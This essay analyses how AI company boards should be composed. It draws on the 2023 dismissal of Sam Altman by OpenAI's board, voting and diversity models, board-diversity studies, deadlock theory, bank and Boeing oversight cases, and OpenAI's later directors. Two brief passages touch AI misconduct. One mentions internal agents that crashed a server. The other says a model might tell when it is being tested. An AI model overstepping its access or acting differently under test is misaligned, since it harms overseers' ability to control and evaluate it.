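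Both sides have relied on these findings. In a reply to Toner carried by Gizmodo (2024), Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited the review and said the board was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. But the published version is only about 800 words long, and the lawyers reported orally instead of writing a full report, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what evidence the lawyers saw or how they weighed it. The summary's account of the cause is still fairly credible, because Toner gives nearly the same one despite having good reason to dispute the company's version.

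Toner and McCauley reject the part about whether Altman had to go. BGR reports that in a May 2024 article for The Economist they stood by the decision and wrote that several senior leaders had brought the board "grave concerns", including that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". The new board denies their charges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also disputed Toner's claim that his firm had once fired Altman. His objection does not bear directly on what happened at OpenAI, but it suggests that some of her supporting examples were weaker than others.

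Altman answered the central charge under oath, saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. Among commentators, the journalist Kara Swisher thought the board had no legitimate reason to question his candour and called it "a clod of a board", while the AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, argued that all later evidence had supported the directors.

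### Were their outlooks too far apart?

Some evidence suggests that differing views on safety brought down the board. Toner had praised a competitor's caution in print, and Sutskever had defended the dismissal by appealing to the mission. Over the weekend, directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Sutskever testified that he disliked the idea and that the others were more open to it. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that when a company lawyer told Toner that the directors might breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart, she took this as an attempt to intimidate her. Few directors of an ordinary company would have been so willing to let it collapse, but Toner answered that the nonprofit's mission came first.

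But the people who know most about the decision say that safety was not the reason for it. When she resigned, Toner wrote that the board had acted to preserve its ability to supervise the company, not to slow OpenAI's work. Shear, who asked about the reasons before taking the job, said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner says a rumour that the board had panicked over a research breakthrough called Q* was "totally false". They may all have preferred an explanation that made the board look less ideological, but the outside review supports their account, and no document has emerged in which the four directors object to a particular release or ask for a slower schedule.

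Safety and trust are hard to separate, though. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Distrust of a chief executive can also look like disagreement about risk. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw. A director who trusts the chief executive to report all 10 can vote to release any model he calls sound. A director who suspects that he conceals half of the flaws would expect him to call 95 models sound, of which 5, or about 5.3 percent, are flawed.

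Lind and Marsh, the two invented directors from the earlier example, would now disagree. If Lind accepts at most a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw and Marsh accepts 6 percent, she votes against release and he votes for it. Their different limits did not split their votes as long as they trusted the reports. If the chief executive concealed every flaw, they would learn nothing from a reassuring report, the chance would go back to 10 percent, and both would vote no.

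This evidence doesn't show that a board should seat only directors who agree about risk. The OpenAI directors disagreed about safety much less than people assumed at the time, and they hardly debated it. A company that seats directors with different outlooks should expect the more cautious ones to object sooner when reports are incomplete. Their objections might be useful to everyone if the other directors don't dismiss them as ideology.

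### Were the four who voted too much alike?

Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators in November 2023 attributed the dismissal to the movement. The four directors also seem to have badly underestimated how the staff would respond, a mistake that might be typical of a like-minded group. The outside review found that the board had not expected to destabilise the company. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that when Toner was asked on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known that it would be painful. Her account is compatible with the review's finding, since the directors could have expected pain without expecting nearly the whole workforce to threaten to resign.

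The group was less uniform than its reputation suggests. Only Sutskever was a leading AI researcher, which counts against the idea, attributed to Tallarita, that the board held too many AI experts. D'Angelo ran a company and had earlier been Facebook's chief technology officer. Sutskever worked among the employees every day but failed to anticipate their reaction, then changed his mind within three days. In the 2026 interview, Toner said that the effort to make AI do what its users intend is not on track to succeed, but she also said that people in the AI safety movement who call certain capabilities too dangerous to spread underestimate how well society adapts. She may have thought differently in 2023, but her views then did not lead her to seek a slowdown.

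How the four deliberated probably mattered more than how alike they were. They had good reason to exclude Altman and Brockman from their discussions, but doing so left out the two directors most likely to contest the evidence or predict the staff's response. The four already agreed about the main question. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in such matters.

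This suggests looking for at least one director who has helped remove a chief executive. Whatever their view of AI risk, such a director could have pressed the OpenAI board to prepare a successor and explain its decision publicly. More varied views on safety would probably not have provided what the board lacked.

### Could any board have supervised on that information?

The strongest part of the directors' case is the testimony that Altman misled colleagues. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, the staff committee that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She also described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another"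 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

Murati's evidence deserves particular weight because she helped to bring Altman back, so she can hardly have invented these complaints to justify his dismissal. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that they were hearing that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. But these accounts are not fully independent, because much of what the directors knew in October 2023 came from Sutskever, who had got it from Murati. Agreement among three or four witnesses is weaker evidence if they drew partly on the same source. Altman also had no chance to reply before the vote.

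Even accurate reports would have been hard to interpret. In a video deposition covered in The Verge's live reporting on the trial (Lopatto, 2026), Toner said that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" because there is no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe. She said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

A director who thought AI was harmless would have faced most of the same difficulty, because he would still have needed to know about a product launch, the chief executive's financial interests and whether the company followed its own rules. The loss of trust therefore explains the dismissal better than differing views on safety do. It also explains why Sutskever and D'Angelo, with their very different backgrounds, voted with Toner and McCauley.

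A company choosing directors might therefore look for people who ask for documents, notice when two executives describe the same event differently, and have enough time to do both. Technical knowledge would help with some of this, but not much if every document came through the chief executive. The OpenAI directors learned most of what they knew because two executives chose to approach them. Toner said in the Decoder interview that things are in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy, and she argued for different structures and for more people with more perspectives.

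### The power of staff and investors

The board's legal right to dismiss the chief executive was never in serious doubt, but Microsoft and the staff could cripple the company by leaving. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion but had delivered only part of it, according to Fortune (2023). The journalist Jeremy Kahn, quoted in the same article, called the structure "basically a time bomb" because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing power, which gave Microsoft control that no document recorded. In podcast remarks that California Insider quotes from the trial, Altman said that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own.

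The threat to leave looks serious in retrospect. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore Altman. It is less clear why so many employees signed. They may have feared for their valuable equity. Altman gives a kinder explanation in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), crediting the support to having gathered people who shared a mission. Toner has suggested that many staff believed the only options were Altman's return or the end of the company, and that some were afraid of him.

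The board may not have been bound to lose. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been waiting to see who would prevail, without realising that the outcome depended on her. If Murati had defended the decision publicly, and the board had published its examples on the first day, some employees might have waited before signing. In *OpenAI Part 5*, a podcast episode about the affair, Huet (2024) credits Altman's "expert political maneuvering", so a less skilful chief executive might have failed to return. The board's gains from the settlement included the outside review and a period in which Altman had no seat.

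A recent reversal at Nvidia shows that companies without OpenAI's unusual structure can have the same problem. On November 12, 2026, the chip maker announced that Jensen Huang, its chief executive for 33 years, was leaving immediately, and gave no reason. He was soon reinstated. In Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, a columnist writes that Nvidia's directors lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had. He suggests that Huang's loyalty to President Trump helped him. If so, Huang's return would have depended more on political backing than on staff or computing power. These events are only days old, and an opinion column is thin evidence for them.

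Choosing different directors would not have reduced the power of Microsoft or the staff, so a company that wants its board to be able to remove a chief executive would have to prepare in other ways, for example by agreeing in advance who would take over and by avoiding dependence on one supplier. Directors could ask about those arrangements before they accept a seat. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that Toner and McCauley concluded in an article for The Economist that OpenAI's self-governance was not enough to serve the public without regulation.

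## Do boards decide better when their directors think differently?

The OpenAI board of 2023 is a single case, and more varied views would probably not have saved it. The general argument for varied views is that people who think differently make different mistakes, so a majority can be right when some members are wrong. The arithmetic is sound, but studies of real boards give the argument mixed support, and they measure profits, share prices and patents, not safety.

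### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose five directors must judge whether a model's safeguards will hold against attackers, a question that has a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. Each director is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one director's error makes another's no more likely. The board gets the right answer if at least three of the five do.

Suppose a board has five members, each independently right with probability 0.7. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 0.360, since any of the five could be the one who errs. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.309. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for each member. Political scientists call this the jury theorem, after work by the eighteenth-century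 French mathematician Condorcet.

If the five directors always make the same mistakes, the board is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single director. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, the board is right 77 percent of the time (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 84).

Independence can therefore make up for some lack of individual skill. Five independent directors who were each right 61 percent of the time would do as well as five identical ones who were right 70 percent of the time. But independence makes a board's decisions worse if its directors are wrong more often than right. If each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. Nobody has a track record at predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened, so a company can't be sure its directors would be right more than half the time.

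Directors who think differently may still make the same mistakes, because they may all rely on the same report. Suppose managers give the board a misleading briefing in one case out of five, and every director goes wrong. In the other cases each director is independently right 87.5 percent of the time, which keeps their individual accuracy at 70 percent. A majority of five is then right 79 percent of the time, and adding directors could never raise that above 80 percent. The OpenAI directors had a version of this problem in 2023, and a second source of information might have helped them more than a wider range of views.

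Averaging estimates can use more of what directors know than voting does. In the earlier example, Lind and Marsh put the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 2 percent and 0.2 percent. They would tie in a vote, but if they average their estimates to 1.1 percent, waiting for safeguards that halve the risk avoids an expected loss of $550 million. That is more than the $400 million cost of waiting, so both could support a delay.

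The social scientist Scott Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that people with diverse tools can predict better than people of higher individual ability. One reason is that the squared error of a group's average guess exactly equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. Suppose three directors guess that a safeguard will take 2, 3 and 10 months to build, and it takes 4. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 36, which average 13.7, and the variance of their guesses is 12.7. The difference is 1, which is the squared error of their average guess, 5 months. Strange guesses aren't valuable in themselves, though. If the third director had guessed 16 months, the guesses would have varied more, but their average would have been 7 and its squared error 9.

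### Disagreement that voting does not average away

This works because there is a true answer for the guesses to scatter around. A director's safety outlook also includes how much risk they will accept, and there is no comparable true answer about how much they should. Even if the right limit were whatever the public would tolerate, nobody could check a vote against it afterwards.

Suppose five directors agree that a model has a 3 percent chance of a serious flaw, but the highest chance they will accept is 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 percent respectively. They would vote three to two for release. Better evidence would change that decision only if it raised their shared estimate above 4 percent, the middle director's limit. A board with limits of 3.8, 3.9, 4, 4.1 and 4.2 percent would be much more uniform, but it would make the same decision as the first board at every level of risk.

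Under majority voting, a company could greatly widen its board's range of attitudes to risk without changing any decisions. Replacing the middle director with someone whose limit was 2.5 percent would change the result, although it would hardly alter the board's diversity. Directors at the extremes could still influence decisions by finding facts that move everyone's estimate, or by forming a majority on a small committee that can halt a release.

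### The case for varied problem-solvers

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Page and Lu Hong of Loyola University in Chicago made a stronger claim for diversity. They modelled people as representing problems and searching for solutions in different ways. When they selected teams from a large pool of capable solvers, a randomly chosen team did better than a team of the best individual performers. Their explanation was that the best performers in a large pool tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

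For example, two security specialists might each spot the same seven of ten weaknesses in a release plan. A lawyer might spot only four, but these include the three that the specialists miss, so one specialist and the lawyer would together find all ten instead of seven. University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a news release about the research, explains that diversity here meant differences in how people approach problems, not necessarily in race, gender, age or life experience. That is close to what Tallarita means by cognitive distance.

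In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. The theorem does depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that for any solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it, so a large enough random team will almost certainly include the person it needs. It also allows the pool to contain many copies of the same solver, so the team of top performers can be one person repeated, who always gets stuck in the same place. Few real companies face a choice between a team with every useful skill and a team of identical people.

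*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* re-ran Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. This seems fair. As in the lawyer example, a weaker reviewer who sees what others miss is worth having, but that gives no general rule for how much expertise a board should give up. The solvers in the models also agree on what makes one solution better than another. That is roughly true of directors looking for security holes, but not of directors arguing about how much delay is worthwhile.

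### What studies of listed companies have found

Finance researchers have compared large American companies with more and less diverse boards. They cannot observe what directors think, so they infer it from public records.

Since 2010 American listed companies have had to explain why they nominated each director. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, in *Director skill sets*, used software to identify 20 kinds of skill in these statements. The typical board had ten. Companies whose boards had about three more skills tended to have a Tobin's Q (market value relative to the accounting value of assets) about 2.4 percent lower, which suggests that investors expected less from them.

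Adams and colleagues suspect that directors with little in common have trouble communicating. A lawyer and a chief executive, for example, may approach the same problem so differently that neither follows the other's reasoning. Adams and colleagues found partial support for this idea in share prices, which reacted about one percentage point better when a departing director had a skill nobody else on the board had. That comparison covers only 343 departures and is statistically weak. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2012) also linked a wider spread of expertise and incentives among directors to lower company value.

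These results fit the idea that directors can think too differently from one another, but a company's description of its own directors is a crude measure of how they think. The retailer J.C. Penney justified nominating a university president partly by his insight into communicating with younger customers. Counting directors' skills also doesn't measure how deep those skills are.

Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2016), in *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, built an index from directors' sex, age, ethnicity, college, financial expertise and number of other board seats. Companies with more diverse boards had steadier share prices, borrowed less, paid higher dividends and changed their policies less from year to year. Bernile and colleagues think this is because directors with different views block each other's more extreme ideas. Companies with more diverse boards also performed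 better financially, which is hard to reconcile with Adams and colleagues' result.

Giannetti and Zhao (2018), in *Board Ancestral Diversity and Firm Performance Volatility*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about stability. They used ancestry as a stand-in for opinions and values, and inferred it by matching directors' surnames to records of passengers who arrived by ship in New York between 1820 and 1957. They measured a board's diversity as the chance that two directors picked at random have different origins. For a board of ten with five British, three German and two Italian surnames, this is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.62. Companies with more diverse boards had more volatile share prices and earnings and changed strategy more often, and analysts made larger errors in forecasting their profits.

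Giannetti and Zhao draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting to explain this. Suppose three directors must choose whether to release a model to everyone, release it only to selected customers, or delay it. Ames prefers a full release, then a restricted one, then delay. Boyd prefers a restricted release, then delay, then a full one. Cole thinks restrictions are useless because models leak, so he prefers delay, then a full release, then a restricted one. Two of the three prefer a full release to a restricted one, two prefer a restricted release to delay, and two prefer delay to a full release. The outcome depends on which two options the chair puts to the vote first, so a board could reverse itself between meetings even if no director changed their mind.

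The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity, which is roughly the difference between a typical board and a noticeably more diverse one.

| Study | American companies | Diversity measure | Outcome | Ordinary comparison | With an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 1,031 companies, 2010–2013 | Number of skills on the board | Tobin's Q | 2.4% lower | 32% lower |
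| Bernile and colleagues | 21,572 yearly observations, 1996–2014 | Index of six traits | Yearly volatility of share returns | 0.8 percentage points lower | 24 points lower |
| Giannetti and Zhao | 2,947 companies, 1996–2014 | Ancestry inferred from surnames | Yearly volatility of share returns | Higher by 2% of a standard deviation | Higher by over 40% of a standard deviation |

The last column shows how each study tried to separate cause from effect. A risky company might choose a diverse board because it needs one, so a simple comparison could mislead. The studies therefore used instruments, which affect a board's diversity but should not otherwise affect the company's results. Bernile and colleagues used the diversity of potential directors who lived one nonstop flight from headquarters, since directors are easier to recruit if they don't have to change planes. Giannetti and Zhao used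 the mix of ancestries in the county around a company's headquarters. Adams and colleagues used the time each company had to respond to the new disclosure rule and whether it was near a major airport.

In all three studies, using the instrument made the estimate 13 to 30 times larger. Adams and colleagues say that their figure of 32 percent is clearly too large. The other two estimates deserve similar caution because a large difference in the instrument shifted board diversity by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The method divides by that small number, so it would magnify about twentyfold any other influence that flight routes or local populations might have on share prices.

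Ordinary comparisons show smaller effects. Bernile and colleagues' 24 points is about one standard deviation of volatility, so their 0.8 points is about 3 percent of a standard deviation. Giannetti and Zhao found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, for largely the same companies in the same years. Bernile and colleagues tested ethnic diversity separately and could not reproduce Giannetti and Zhao's result, though they classified ethnicity differently.

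Perhaps a board is more stable when its directors have varied careers, but less stable when they have varied values. Giannetti and Zhao found some sign of this, since diversity of industry experience also tended to go with lower volatility in their data. If so, a company that wants directors with different safety outlooks would have a problem, because those outlooks are partly a matter of values. But surnames are a very rough guide to values, and these effects are small enough that I would not choose directors based on them.

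The evidence on friction is also unsettled. Giannetti and Zhao found that boards with more varied ancestry met more often and lost directors faster. The 2016 version of Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker's study linked diversity to signs of conflict, such as directors leaving, but their 2018 summary of the published article reported no evidence of more conflict. The summary also reported that diversity steadied companies less when the whole stock market was volatile, perhaps because a mixed board is slower to react. The 2016 version found a stronger steadying effect in companies that spend heavily on research. An AI company spends heavily on research but may also need to react fast, so these two findings point to opposite conclusions about how much diversity would steady it.

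The two teams do agree that companies with diverse boards tend to have more patents and more heavily cited ones. At a company building powerful AI, more invention would not necessarily improve safety and could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Giannetti and Zhao also found that diverse boards were no more likely than others to replace a chief executive after poor results. If that held at an AI company, a diverse board might give better advice without supervising managers more closely.

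Profit and share prices are poor measures of the decisions that matter most here. When Lind votes to wait, the company loses sales and profit, while most of the damage she avoids would have fallen on people outside the company. By Adams and colleagues' measure, her vote would probably count against the board. All three studies also leave out banks, where researchers have asked more directly whether expert directors limit risk.

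More recent work suggests that companies still choose directors mainly for their career experience. *Assessing Skills and Experience on US Boards* (Wendt, Wenger and Nolledo, 2026), a review of large American companies by the shareholder-voting adviser Glass Lewis, found that boards most often seek experience as a senior executive, followed by experience in managing staff, in the company's industry and in finance or risk. A director's experience in these areas does not show what they think about safety.

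### Faultlines

How directors' differences overlap matters, as well as how large they are. In 1998 the management researchers Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea of a faultline, a split that forms when several differences between members divide a group along the same line.

A board of four could have two AI researchers who worry a lot about catastrophe and two business executives who don't. Dividing it into those pairs accounts for all the variation in career and outlook. Another board could have one worried researcher, one unworried researcher, one worried executive and one unworried executive. No division of that board into pairs accounts for more than half of the variation, because any two directors who share an outlook have different careers. An index that adds up diversity trait by trait, like Bernile and colleagues', would give both boards the same score, because each is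 half researchers and half worried.

A director on the divided board who changes her mind about a release also breaks with the people who share her background and vocabulary, while a director on the mixed board always has something in common with someone on the other side. Lau and Murnighan also argued that a faultline can have no effect until an issue activates it, so a board might work well for years and then split over its first serious safety decision.

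They expected the danger to be greatest at moderate levels of diversity, because people who are all alike have nothing to divide them and people who differ in every respect can't form camps. This complicates the simple model of cognitive distance, in which a moderate distance was best.

In 2011 Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel combined the results of 39 studies in a meta-analysis. Groups with stronger faultlines had more conflict over the work and more personal conflict, were less cohesive, and performed worse. The effects were larger in laboratory groups than in real organisations. Most of this research concerns traits such as sex, race and age, so applying it to differing views on safety is an inference, though a plausible one.

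A company that wants directors who are worried about safety and directors who aren't could look for a worried executive and an unworried researcher, as well as the more familiar worried researcher and unworried executive. This would make it harder for directors to dismiss caution as the habit of one profession.

### Boards that block what they prefer

Directors may also fail to act when they agree about what is best today. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020), in *Deadlock on the Board*, cite a survey in which 67 percent of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues, and 30 percent had met a dispute that threatened the company's survival. (In an earlier summary of the research, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Deadlock on the Board* (2018), they gave the second figure as 37 percent.)

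Their explanation is that directors protect their future bargaining power. Suppose a board has a poor chief executive, and every director thinks a particular candidate would do a better job. Some directors are especially fond of the candidate and would resist replacing him later. The others fear they could then never appoint their own favourite, so they vote to keep the current chief executive, who will be easier to remove.

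In the model, a board votes at two dates, and at each date one new candidate is available. Every candidate has a quality, v, between 0 and 1, which all directors value. A director also gets a private benefit, b, if a candidate of her favourite type holds the job. That type turns up with probability p, and she gives the second date a weight δ relative to the first. On a board where no majority shares a favourite, the second vote simply goes to the better candidate, because nobody has any later vote to protect. A director whose favourite isn't on offer at the first date therefore values having a chief executive of quality v at

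v + δ × [(1 + v²)/2 + (1 − v) × p × b].

The first term is the quality she gets now, and (1 + v²)/2 is the quality she can expect after the second vote. The last part is her chance of getting her favourite, multiplied by what that is worth to her. This part shrinks as v rises, because a better chief executive is harder to beat.

Suppose the current chief executive has quality 0.2 and the alternative has quality 0.6, with p = 0.2, b = 4 and δ = 5. For directors whose favourite is not on offer, keeping the current chief executive is worth 0.2 + 5 × (0.52 + 0.64), or 6.0, and appointing the alternative is worth 0.6 + 5 × (0.68 + 0.32), or 5.6. These directors are the majority, so the board keeps the worse chief executive. If δ falls to 1 because directors expect to leave soon, keeping the current one is worth 1.36 and appointing the alternative is worth 1.6, so the board makes the change. Donaldson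 and colleagues conclude that long terms of office can make deadlock worse. The same reasoning can lead a board to replace a good chief executive with a weak one who will be easy to remove.

Meg Whitman withdrew from Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive because she found the board too fractured. Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* reports that the company went months without a chief executive, although everyone seemed to agree that any of the alternatives would have been better than none.

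With the numbers above, deadlock requires a b of at least 3, which means a director must value getting her favourite type of chief executive at least three times as much as the whole difference between the worst chief executive and the best. Few directors of an ordinary company care that much about anything beyond its success. But someone who thinks the choice of chief executive affects the chance of a catastrophe might care that much, and Toner was prepared to let OpenAI collapse for the sake of its mission. The model may therefore fit AI companies better than most others.

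Donaldson and colleagues find that a diverse board serves shareholders better when directors' biases are small, but a board whose majority shares a bias serves them better when biases are large. The like-minded majority gets its way too often, but it has no reason to block good options. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post concludes that opposite biases don't cancel out. If a company adds a director who is enthusiastic about rapid progress to balance one who is very worried about safety, the board may end up doing nothing.

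This conclusion needs adjusting for AI companies, because the economic model measures a board's performance only by what shareholders gain. A majority that insists on caution would count as biased in that model, yet at OpenAI it might be doing what the company's agreement with the attorneys general requires on safety. The harm from deadlock also depends on what happens when the board fails to act. Deadlock delays an AI model if the directors must approve its release, but if managers may release it unless a majority of a four-person committee stops them, a two-to-two split allows the release to go ahead.

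## Must a board choose between safety expertise and business experience?

A board of nine or eleven people has room for both, so companies rarely have to choose. More often, they assume that a safety expert must be cautious, or they seat someone who understands a danger and never set aside time to discuss it. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's board had no specialist in AI safety. It now has two, both on the committee that can halt a release, but neither has a vote on the separate board that runs the business.

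### What each kind of director notices

Suppose managers tell a board that testers tried 200 times to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a new model and failed every time. A specialist would know that this doesn't rule out a success rate of about 1.5 percent, though it sounds conclusive to a director who has never run such a test. If each attempt had a 1.5 percent chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row would still be 5 percent (0.985²⁰⁰), and 100,000 attempts by real users would produce about 1,500 successes. The specialist would also ask how skilled the testers were and whether the model could tell it was being tested.

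Business experience can help a director judge what a delay would cost. In the earlier example, Marsh voted to release a model because a three-month delay would avoid an expected loss of only $100 million and would cost $400 million in sales. A director who has sold software might ask how much of that $400 million the company would really lose. If customers worth $320 million would sign three months later, the company would lose the other $80 million, plus about $6 million in interest on the late money at 8 percent a year. The delay would then cost about $86 million, which is less than the $100 million loss it avoids, so Marsh should vote to wait without changing his view of the danger. Business experience can also favor release, for instance if a rival would sign those customers first and keep them.

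Each kind of director also has typical blind spots. A researcher may not know that a supplier can walk away from a contract, or how quickly staff will turn against a board that surprises them. Two safety researchers from the same small field may share a mistaken assumption that neither questions. Executives are used to risks with known costs and a history, such as lawsuits, fines and bad debts. They may think a danger is remote if it has never cost a company money. They also depend more on managers to explain technical reports, which makes it harder to challenge the managers who wrote them.

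A few people have both safety expertise and business experience, but many of those who know the most advanced AI systems well work for a competitor or own shares in one. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in 2023 because of a similar conflict of interest. A company that insists on finding both in one person may not find anyone independent.

### Bankers who understood the risks

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), by the finance researchers Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. This was true of risk measured from balance sheets and from share prices. These banks did slightly better than others during the boom and considerably worse during the crisis. The researchers were testing a popular explanation for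 the crisis, that bank directors had not understood what their banks were buying.

Minton and colleagues conclude that the experts probably supported the extra risk because it looked good for shareholders at the time. To see why it could, suppose a bank has $100 of assets, $90 of it borrowed and $10 belonging to shareholders. It can make a safe investment that gains $2 for certain, or a risky one with a 90 percent chance of gaining $5 and a 10 percent chance of losing $40. The risky investment gains only $0.50 on average, so the safe one is better for everyone taken together. But shareholders can lose only their $10, and lenders or taxpayers bear the other $30 of the loss. For shareholders, the risky investment therefore gains an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10, or $3.50. A director who understands finance well and serves the shareholders faithfully would choose the risky investment.

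This is an association, and banks that already planned to take more risk may have recruited directors who knew how. German evidence points partly in the other direction. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), the economists Harald Hau and Marcel Thum examined the careers of nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Boards of state-owned banks had less experience of finance and management than those of private banks, and banks whose boards lacked such experience tended to lose more in the crisis. Both findings can be true, because directors need to understand an investment to object to it, but may still favor it once they do.

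Another study suggests that risk managers restrained banks when they had enough rank to make others listen. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on the standing of their risk managers, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored well before the crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses and came through it better.

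An AI company that appoints a distinguished machine-learning researcher could therefore get a director who favors risk, like the financial experts in Minton and colleagues' study. A researcher who understands a model may be more confident of managing it and more excited by what it could do. Lind and Marsh both had doctorates and voted opposite ways. A company that wants a director who will press for caution has to ask candidates about their views on safety, because a list of publications won't settle the question. Most of the damage from an AI accident could fall on outsiders, so directors acting for shareholders have at least as much reason to take risks as they would at the bank, except where rules such as OpenAI's agreement on safety decisions forbid them to consider returns.

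### What Boeing's directors did not hear

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed their main claim to go ahead.

The claim rested on a duty that Delaware judges trace to a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Such claims used to fail nearly always, because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor work. But in 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court revived one against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue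 Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court reasoned that food safety was essential to a company that makes only ice cream.

Zurn treated aircraft safety at Boeing in the same way, and held that the shareholders had alleged enough to support both kinds of breach. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board had no regular time for discussing safety and did not require managers to report on it, so directors heard what managers chose to tell them. After the first crash, they largely accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe and saw the accident mainly as a publicity problem. Boeing argued that it had dealt constantly with the federal aviation regulator, but Zurn did not accept this as a substitute for the board's own oversight.

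She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. So no court found that the directors had acted in bad faith. The ruling also concerns whether a board tried to inform itself, so it would not have made the directors liable for hearing the evidence and reaching a bad decision.

Boeing had already changed its board by then. In 2019 it created an Aerospace Safety Committee under Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submarine officer. It also created a product safety organisation and made engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. The settlement added a director with a background in aviation safety and an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. Giambastiani had been a director since 2009, so the board included someone used to dangerous machinery throughout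 the years in question, but it had not assigned anyone to ask about the MAX.

The new arrangements did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. A committee that meets every few weeks is unlikely to discover missing bolts itself, so it can act on such lapses only if factory workers report them and managers pass the reports on.

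The ruling makes it risky for an AI company's board to have no system for overseeing safety. A Delaware judge could plausibly decide that preventing dangerous behaviour by its models is as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as aircraft safety is to Boeing, though no court appears to have considered the point. Both companies have board committees with safety in their names, but it would be harder to establish whether those committees receive regular reports, including unwelcome ones. If nobody told OpenAI's committee about the agents that crashed an internal server in July 2026, OpenAI had a version of Boeing's problem, even though Boeing had no such committee.

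### OpenAI's directors since 2023

A three-member board replaced the one that dismissed Altman: Adam D'Angelo, who stayed from the old board; Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair; and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. None was an AI safety specialist. The board described itself as initial, and its next appointments also came mostly from business.

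| Date | New directors | Background | Place on the Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | Software executive; economist | Taylor was its first chair |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | Former head of the Gates Foundation; lawyer and former Sony executive; chief executive of Instacart | Seligman, from the start |
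| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Member |
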